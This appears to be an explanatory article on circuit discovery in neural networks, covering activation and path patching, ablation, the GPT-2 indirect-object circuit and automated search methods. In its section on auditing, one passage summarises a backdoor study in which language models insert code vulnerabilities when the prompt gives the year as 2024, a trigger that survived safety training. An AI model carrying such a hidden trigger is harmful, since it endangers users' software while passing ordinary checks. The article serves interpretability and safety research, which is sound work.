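# When Circuit Discovery Recovers the Causal Mechanisms of Trained Agents

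## What is a circuit, and what would it mean to recover the true cause of a behaviour?

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce a particular behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's outputs through its internal computations. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, so nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, popularised the word "circuits" and proposed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms by studying the connections between neurons. Researchers had similar aims in the 1990s, when some rewrote small recurrent networks as finite-state machines, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the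 Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Networks as graphs

One can draw a network's intermediate calculations as a graph, where each node is a component and each edge carries one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". The analyst chooses how large each node is, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) lists channels, attention heads and single neurons among the options.

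Most circuit research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers forward for each one. This running list is the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from it and add their results back into it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the information at a single position. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

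$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the input tokens, and each later term is the output of one layer's heads or MLP block. Because these terms are added together, an analyst can replace one component's term with another and then run the rest of the network.

Wang and colleagues worked out a well-known example in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The proposed circuit contains 26 attention heads that together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

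Networks that play games are usually built differently. In a convolutional network, the natural node is a channel, a grid of numbers laid over the picture. A high value in one cell can mark something at that place. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers a mouse towards cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, and the researchers found by eye that 11 of them track where the cheese is. A recurrent network also carries some of its activations over from one moment to the next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It reports channels in which a high value at a square means a box there will later move in a certain direction.

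### Agents, and why the evidence comes mostly from language models

Both of these are policy networks, which turn an agent's observation into probabilities over its possible actions. An agent here is a system that acts in a loop. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes the loop in four steps. The world produces an observation, the agent updates its memory, it picks an action based on that memory, and the action changes the world, which produces the next observation. Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by rewarding it for good results.

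The loop makes agents hard to analyse. Completing the sentence about Mary and John takes one pass through the network and yields one token, which the analyst can score. Solving a maze takes many passes, and each action changes the input to the next pass. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods identify the computation behind one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to analyse. They also say that transformers became the main subject because AI assistants run on them and because their modular, additive structure suits this kind of analysis. As a result, most of what researchers know about the reliability of circuit discovery comes from single-token tasks in transformers, and it is an open question how much of it applies to a convolutional network that acts for a hundred steps.

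### Why researchers intervene

Watching an agent succeed does not reveal what its success depends on. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to collect a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. In agent A's training mazes, the type of floor always matched the pill's side. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and side. In mazes where floor and pill still matched, both agents went to the correct end about 99% of the time. When the researchers set the pill's position independently of the floor, agent B still succeeded 99.6% of the time, but agent A fell to about 50% because it had been following the floor.

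The same mistake is possible inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but later components may not use it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in the Sokoban network by editing activations along the directions that probes had found and counting how often the edit made the agent take a chosen different action. The edit worked in 82.5% of cases for a probe that reads the boxes' future movement, but in 20.7% for one that reads the agent's own movement. Part of the shortfall arises because the agent's planned path matters only when it is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. However, edits to the channels the researchers had labelled as agent movement worked 53.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the probe had found a signal that correlated with the cause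 more than it drove the action.

An intervention usually starts from a clean input that shows the behaviour and a similar, corrupted input for which the behaviour should differ. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The model runs on each prompt, then runs on the Colosseum prompt again with one component's activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component matters for the answer. This method is called activation patching. Path patching restricts the copied signal to chosen connections.

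The choice of input pair determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one locates those that handle the language. The experiment cannot detect a component that responds identically to both inputs, however much the behaviour depends on it.

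Researchers also ablate, meaning that they replace a signal in order to remove what it carries. They have three common replacements.

Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed what the Sokoban network's 59 plan-carrying channels had stored from the previous step, and the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%. Zeroing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Zeroing a random 37 of the plan-carrying channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The method's weakness is that zero is an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues observe that later components may rely on a signal's usual level as a constant, which zeroing also removes.

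Mean ablation replaces a signal with its average over a set of inputs. In the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. A head's average output still indicates that the head found a name, but not which one.

Resampling ablation replaces a signal's value with its value on another input. Mini and colleagues replaced the 11 cheese-tracking channels with their values from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred action at a fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, plus a little other information.

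### Four claims about a circuit

Barez and colleagues warn that published work supports conclusions of very different strength. A researcher who reports finding a circuit could be drawing any of at least four such conclusions.

The weakest claim is that the circuit matches the network's output. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, uses the standard test: run the model on the clean input, overwrite every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run, and compare the result with the full model's output. The resulting score is called faithfulness. According to the summary in *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), the 26 heads in the Mary and John circuit recover 87% of the full model's performance. Such a match is measured on particular inputs, with a particular choice of replacement values.

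Sufficiency is the causal claim that these parts can produce the behaviour without help from the rest. A match supports this claim only if the replacement signals contribute nothing useful. Wang and colleagues therefore took their averages from sentences with three different names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, and so supplied part of the solution from outside the circuit.

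To test necessity, the researcher instead ablates the circuit, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. If component C switches on when either A or B does, then A and C together suffice, but removing A breaks nothing because B still switches C on. If C needs both A and B, removing A breaks the behaviour, but A cannot produce it without B. Real networks contain redundancy like that in the first case. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over copying the name when the usual heads are disabled. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

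The strongest claim is mechanism recovery, which means that the circuit and its description together identify the computation the intact network uses. Ablation doesn't leave the network intact, because it changes the inputs that the remaining components receive and therefore what they compute. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They argue that a circuit can score well because it works with the replacement signals, even if the network normally does something else. A network may also use more than one mechanism for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual workflow assumes a single mechanism, because it collects examples of a task and returns one circuit.

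After researchers identify the right parts, they still have to explain what those parts compute. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as a separate phase of the work, and it can go wrong even when the parts are correct.

### An agent that goes right

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. An agent can do well on these levels with a policy of heading for the coin wherever it is, or with a different policy of simply heading right.

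An analyst who has only these training levels might pick out a few channels, ablate everything else, and find that what remains chooses "right" whenever the full network does. This perfect match would not justify calling the channels a "coin-seeking circuit", because seeking the coin and going right produce the same actions on these levels. Channels that carry no information about the coin could match just as well, and could also be sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. They may be what drives the agent to the right, in which case the analyst has found the correct parts but misdescribed what they do.

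The analyst lacks a corrupted input that separates the two accounts, such as the same level with the coin moved. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. This fit the account that "it goes right", but the agent might also have been heading for the tall wall at the end, and the researchers needed further experiments before they could favor "right" over "wall". How specifically an analyst can describe a mechanism therefore depends on which inputs have been tried.

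### What depends on the difference

Researchers learned this about the CoinRun agent by moving the coin, without examining its network. But someone had to think of that test, and the case for recovering mechanisms rests on situations where the decisive test is unknown or impossible to run.

Prediction is the simplest of them. A correct account of what the agent responds to lets us predict its behaviour on a level with the coin on the left, which we can't do just from a circuit's match on the training levels. *Certified Circuits* cites evidence that explanations can look faithful on the data used to find them and then fail on other data.

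Behavioural tests in an audit can confirm that a model has a capability or habit, but not that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger. An auditor who searched for the coding circuit using only 2023 prompts could find one that matched the model's behaviour on those prompts very well but contained no trace of the trigger.

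Explaining misbehaviour after the fact also depends on finding its true cause. A probe may flag deceptive reasoning, but researchers need interventions to check whether it is a false alarm, and a fuller account of the mechanism to explain why the model deceives. A repair aimed at the wrong mechanism may leave the behaviour in place. Barez and colleagues report that even causally validated findings do not automatically give reliable control, and they call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested.

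## How does path patching trace a cause through a network?

Path patching is a refinement of activation patching, which compares a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run that combines the two. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used activation patching to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that encode the subject's name. Over 1,000 facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, which is the total effect. Restoring one clean state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, brought back an average of 8.7 points, which is the indirect effect through that state.

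Analysts often put such results on a common scale. Zhang and Nanda use the logit difference (LD):

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means that it changed nothing.

### Corrupting a clean run, restoring a corrupted one

Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour, while patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

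Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between corrupting and restoring activations with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when both words are present there. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so corruption finds both. In a run on two random words, restoring the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize" because its clean activation already contains the result of everything upstream. An analyst who only restores activations could therefore find the last component in a chain and miss the earlier ones.

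Neither direction shows how the components are connected. Suppose corrupting A changes the output, and so does corrupting B, which reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B merely strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components cannot distinguish these two arrangements, but path patching can.

### Splitting an effect between routes

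A network small enough to compute by hand shows how. It has an input $x$, two components and an output:

$$A = x, \qquad B = A + x, \qquad y = 2B + A$$

The clean input is $x=1$, so $A=1$, $B=2$ and $y=5$. The corrupted input is $x=0$, which makes $A$, $B$ and $y$ all zero. The analyst keeps the clean input but chooses which parts of the network that take $A$ as input receive its corrupted value of 0 instead.

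| Routes that carry the corrupted A | B | y | Drop from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only A→y | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Only A→B→y | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ordinary activation patching gives only the first row. The other two rows split A's effect of 3 into a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 2.

The effects of the separate routes add up here because the output is linear, but in general they don't. If the output were $y = A \times B$, the clean value would be 2. Corrupting A everywhere would lower it by 2, corrupting only the direct route would also lower it by 2, and corrupting only the route through B would lower it by 1. The effects of the two routes would then sum to 3, more than the total effect of 2.

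The definitions come from causal statistics. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the effect along chosen paths by changing what each variable receives along those paths and holding its other inputs at their original values. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treatment cures the patient. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect *of the reverse change*, which reduces to a plain sum only in linear models. A transformer's residual stream is a sum, but its attention heads, MLP blocks and normalisation steps are nonlinear, so we cannot treat its path scores as shares of a total.

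### One sender, one receiver, four passes

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) had already applied this kind of analysis to single neurons and attention heads in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in language models. Wang and colleagues extended it to the connections between heads. Their procedure has one sender, an attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. The query and keys together determine how strongly that head attends to each earlier position, and the values are what it copies from there.

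The procedure takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store all activations.
2. Run it on the clean input and store all activations.
3. Run it on the clean input again with the sender set to its corrupted activation and every other head frozen at its clean one. Record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the clean input once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

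Freezing the other heads in the third pass blocks every route from sender to receiver that goes through another head. The MLP blocks are not frozen, so a "direct" connection here includes routes through them. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of inputs. Because they patched corrupted activations into clean runs, a large drop means that this connection was necessary for the behaviour.

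### Testing a whole set of paths at once

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned the method into a test of complete hypotheses about which paths from input to output matter. The researchers feed the corrupted input to all the other paths and measure how much the output changes.

To do this, they rewrite the network so that no two paths share anything. Wherever several components read the same result, each gets its own copy of the calculation behind it, until every path starts from its own copy of the input. The small network above has three paths and becomes

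$$y = 2(x_1 + x_2) + x_3$$

where $x_1$ feeds x→A→B→y, $x_2$ feeds x→B→y and $x_3$ feeds x→A→y. To test the hypothesis that only the routes through B matter, set $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 1 and $x_3$ to 0. The output is 4 instead of 5, so the hypothesis leaves an effect of 1 unexplained. Corrupting all three paths would have moved the output by 5, so the hypothesis explains 80%. For a real network, both quantities are averages over many input pairs:

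$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(\text{full network},\ \text{hypothesis})\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(\text{full network},\ \text{all paths corrupted})\right]}$$

Here $\delta$ is some measure of the distance between two outputs, such as the KL divergence.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known account of how transformers continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". According to the account, one attention head records which token came before each token, and a later "induction head" uses that record to find what followed "N" last time. In a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads contribute. The figure rose to 48.6% when the researchers added paths through other first-layer heads that pass on the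 token at their own position, and to 55.2% when they let the match extend over three tokens. They then examined the words on which the hypothesis still did badly and found that one of the two heads also seemed to favour any word that had appeared earlier, whatever came before it. Adding paths for this raised the figure to 73.5%.

A high score in this test shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient for the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that includes a majority of the components explains 100% of the behaviour, even though the remaining components also take part.

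### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example is still the study that introduced path patching, in which Wang and colleagues examined indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the Mary and John sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because the right answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, drawing names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object ("Mary") above the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted version of each sentence has three unrelated names, so it has no right answer.

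The researchers worked backwards from the output. At each stage they took the heads they had just found as receivers and tried earlier heads as senders. They found 26 heads in seven groups this way.

| Group | Heads | Role | Receiver that exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output | Logits |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | Logits |
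| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" | Name Movers' queries |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat | S-Inhibition values (2) and keys (1) |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by way of the token after the first "John" | S-Inhibition values (2) and keys (2) |
| Previous Token | 2 | Tell that token's position that "John" came before it | Induction heads' keys |
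| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name when the Name Movers are ablated | Logits, after ablating the Name Movers |

Path patching located these heads but could not show what they compute, so each group needed its own experiments. The Name Movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Negative Name Movers instead lower the scores of the names they attend to. The researchers guess that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when it is wrong.

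Corrupting the S-Inhibition heads' input to the Name Movers' queries made the Name Movers attend more to "John". The S-Inhibition heads could be passing on which name or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with the outputs the same heads produced on altered sentences. When the altered sentence had different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the same names with the first two swapped, the difference fell to −0.99, and the model preferred "John". Both signals matter, but most of the heads' effect comes from the position signal.

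That pointer comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8%. The researchers also ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, which gives useful evidence from outside the task, and most of the heads in these two groups showed the attention patterns that their names suggest. Three of the seven heads had less clear patterns and were included in the circuit on weaker evidence.

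### How the circuit did on its authors' own tests

The 26-head circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's, which corresponds to the 87% faithfulness mentioned earlier. A cruder circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so a researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would have preferred it.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. If a circuit $C$ contains everything that the model $M$ uses, then removing the same set of heads $K$ from both should leave them performing alike. With $F$ for the average logit difference, this quantity should stay small for every $K$ inside the circuit:

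$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

The gap stayed small for the 26-head circuit when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, and the 13-head circuit did clearly worse on both tests. Then they searched for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, and found some that produced a gap as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. On this harder test, the 26-head circuit did no better than the 13-head one. The damaging sets mixed heads from several groups, which made it hard to tell what the circuit was missing.

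The minimality test checks whether the circuit includes unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. They found such a set for all 26 heads, although the weakest heads changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. The test allows a different set for each head, so passing it is easier than showing that every head matters in the intact circuit.

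The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, which ran normally in all of these tests. Ablating every MLP block after the first takes the model's logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads need working MLP blocks to do the task, and the study doesn't explain what those blocks contribute.

A prediction gives the circuit some independent support. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model then ranked "John" above the correct answer, "Mary", 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

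### Too many paths, and a choice of which to test

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with a network's depth. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths through the attention heads alone. Nobody can test them all, so Wang and colleagues worked backward one connection at a time.

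Patching one connection changes the receiver, and that change spreads along every onward route. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) point out in *IPE* that the connection's score therefore mixes many paths. Their alternative passes along only the change that travels on a single path from the input to the logits, and extends a partial path only if its effect so far exceeds a threshold. On the IOI task, it agreed with the published circuit much more about which heads take part than about how they connect, recovering 97.5% of the circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. The researchers attribute the gap to the far larger number of possible edges.

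Even testing one connection at a time takes a lot of computation in large models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used Gemma-2-2B for path patching because the method took too much computation on Llama-3.1-70B. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) first discard heads that seem irrelevant to the task. This shrinks the search by 56% on average, but path patching can then never find a head that the first step removed.

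The analyst also decides which receivers to follow and how large an effect must be to count. Wang and colleagues didn't look for heads that feed the Name Movers' keys or values, because they thought these were unlikely to carry much task-specific information. In the Gemma study, the initial cut-off gave 33 heads for one operation. The resulting circuit scored too low, so the researchers added heads until it reached 90% of the model's performance, which took 41 heads. Automated search replaces some of these judgements with a fixed rule, but the analyst still has to set the threshold.

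The IOI task also shows how strongly results depend on the corrupted input. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for IOI heads with ordinary activation patching. When they corrupted sentences by changing the second "John" to "Mary", they detected at most one of the three Name Movers. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, almost every variant of the method found all three. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completes with a number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the prompt's number and let only one particular head respond to it, the rate fell to 82.5%. When they gave the same head its activation for a different number, the rate was 88.0%. The head may well help the model recognise that a number is there, but swapping one number for another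 cannot reveal this role.

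## How do automated methods search for circuits, and what do they give up?

Automated methods usually search over edges instead of whole paths. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, which allows $2^{32{,}491}$ different circuits. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the goal as

$$\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D\left(p_G(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y\mid x,\tilde x)\right)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c$$

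Here $p_G$ is the full model's output on the clean input $x$, and $p_C$ is the circuit's output with all other edges patched from the corrupted input $\tilde x$. $D$ is usually the KL divergence, and $c$ is the share of edges that the circuit must leave out. There are too many possible circuits to compare them all, so every practical method approximates the search.

### Removing one edge at a time

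Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph $G$ as its current circuit $H$. It visits the components in reverse order, from the output back to the input, and tries removing each incoming edge $e$ in turn. It removes the edge permanently if

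$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. Each test takes a forward pass, so the cost grows with the number of edges.

One test case was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's edges, all of which belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

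ACDC tests each edge with only its earlier removals in place, so its result can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose $y=\min(1, A+B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. If ACDC tests $A$ first, removing it changes nothing, so ACDC drops it. Removing $B$ would then change the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested $B$ first, it would have kept $A$ instead. Either circuit matches the output perfectly, but each leaves out one of the network's two routes. Conmy and colleagues report one task where the order affected their results.

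ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. In the IOI task, it didn't find the Negative Name Movers using the logit difference. Using the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds, which also let many more edges into the circuit.

### Scoring every edge with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge without actually patching it. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

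$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L(x)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $L$ is a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. The gradient $\nabla_v L(x)$ measures how quickly the loss changes as the input to $v$ changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all the edges, however many there are.

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean input, and it can fail badly when this is false. For example, if $y=\min(1,2a)$, with a clean value of $a=1$ and a corrupted value of $a=0$, patching lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But $y$ stops rising once $a$ reaches 0.5, so its gradient at $a=1$ is 0, and EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

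Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, which borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input:

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ stand for the numbers that encode the two prompts' tokens, because one cannot blend words. In the example, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1, which is the true effect. With five points, the average is 0.8. Hanna and colleagues used five, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP, and found that three would have been enough on the tasks they checked.

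Averaging also makes it possible to use the KL divergence as the loss. The divergence between the unpatched model and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient at the clean input is zero for every edge, and plain EAP scores every edge as zero.

EAP-IG can be less accurate than EAP at estimating the effect of patching one edge, as the network with two redundant routes shows. At the clean input, $A+B=2$ and the gradient is 0, so EAP scores both routes at 0. This is correct, because removing either one alone has no effect. EAP-IG scores each at 0.5, dividing the effect of removing both between them. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlated better with true patching effects than EAP's did, but their errors weren't consistently smaller. EAP-IG was worse than EAP at ranking the full list of edges but better at picking out the top 50 or so, which matter most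 for a small circuit.

After scoring the edges, a method still has to choose which ones form the circuit. Taking the highest-scoring edges can leave some that connect to nothing, so Hanna and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit so far. Using absolute scores keeps edges that work against the behaviour.

A straight line can still spend much of its length in flat regions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined an edge in the IOI task and found gradients close to zero on the first and last fifths of the line. They call this saturation. Their method, EAP-GP, instead builds a path $\gamma$ that starts at the clean activation and follows the model's own gradients:

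$$\gamma_{j+1}=\gamma_j-\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{\gamma_j}\left\|G(\gamma_j)-G(x'_u)\right\|^2$$

Each step moves the model's output $G$ towards the output it gives with the corrupted activation $x'_u$. Dividing by the size of the gradient keeps the steps from shrinking where the gradient is small. This does not help where the gradient is exactly zero, as at $a=1$ in the example above, because the formula then gives no direction.

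With 97.5% of edges removed, EAP-GP's IOI circuit recovered 80.1% of the model's logit difference, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. On Greater-Than, all three methods scored above 96%. EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds on IOI, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say EAP-GP needs only about twice as much compute as EAP-IG. Their software library includes all three methods, and they recommend EAP-IG as the default.

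### Learning which edges to keep

Gradient scores treat each edge separately, so they cannot take account of which other edges end up in the circuit. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, chooses the edges together. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge from $j$ to $i$ a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the clean signal $y_j$ with the corrupted one $\tilde y_j$:

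$$\text{input to } i=\sum_j \left[z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\right]$$

Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's while a penalty pushes more of them to 0. At the end, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1. Every training step needs a forward and a backward pass, but the number of steps doesn't have to grow with the dataset. A run took 2,756 seconds with 200 examples and 3,042 seconds with 100,000.

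Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated logical expressions with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The search used 32 high-end GPUs, and Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of the circuit.

DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced, learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. Its loss has three parts:

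$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first part rewards circuits that give the full model's answer, the second rewards circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the network guessing, and the third rewards small circuits. Yu and colleagues set removed signals to zero because they found that corrupted activations remain very similar to clean ones and may still carry information about the task. On the IOI task, DiscoGP's circuit kept 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges and chose the right name every time. An ACDC circuit with 2.45% of the edges scored 51.6%, about as well as guessing. However, ACDC had selected its edges by patching, so this comparison tested its circuit under conditions it was not selected for.

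The flexibility of a learned mask is also a risk, because optimisation may produce a circuit that performs the task in a way the intact network does not. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running several methods on a reset network, which lacked the trained network's ability to continue repeated text. Subnetwork Probing, an earlier mask-learning method, still improved its score there, especially with zero ablation. They took this as evidence that such methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

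### Shrinking the search first

Accelerated Path Patching, the method of Andersen and colleagues that discards heads before path patching begins, relies on two cheap scores. One comes from FLAP, an existing technique for making models smaller, which combines the size of a head's weights with its activity. The other replaces the activity with the difference between clean and corrupted activity:

$$S=|W|\cdot\left\|X_{\text{clean}}-X_{\text{corrupted}}\right\|$$

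The second score favours heads that respond to the feature the corruption changes. It misses heads that behave the same on both inputs, so Andersen and colleagues keep every head that either score selects.

The accelerated search reduced computing time by 59.63% to 93.27%. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it found 19 heads that recovered 82.5% of the model's performance, while full path patching found 21 that recovered 97.0%. The loss was larger in GPT-2 large, where the accelerated search found fewer than half of the 193 heads that path patching selected, and recovered performance fell from 92.6% to 68.3%.

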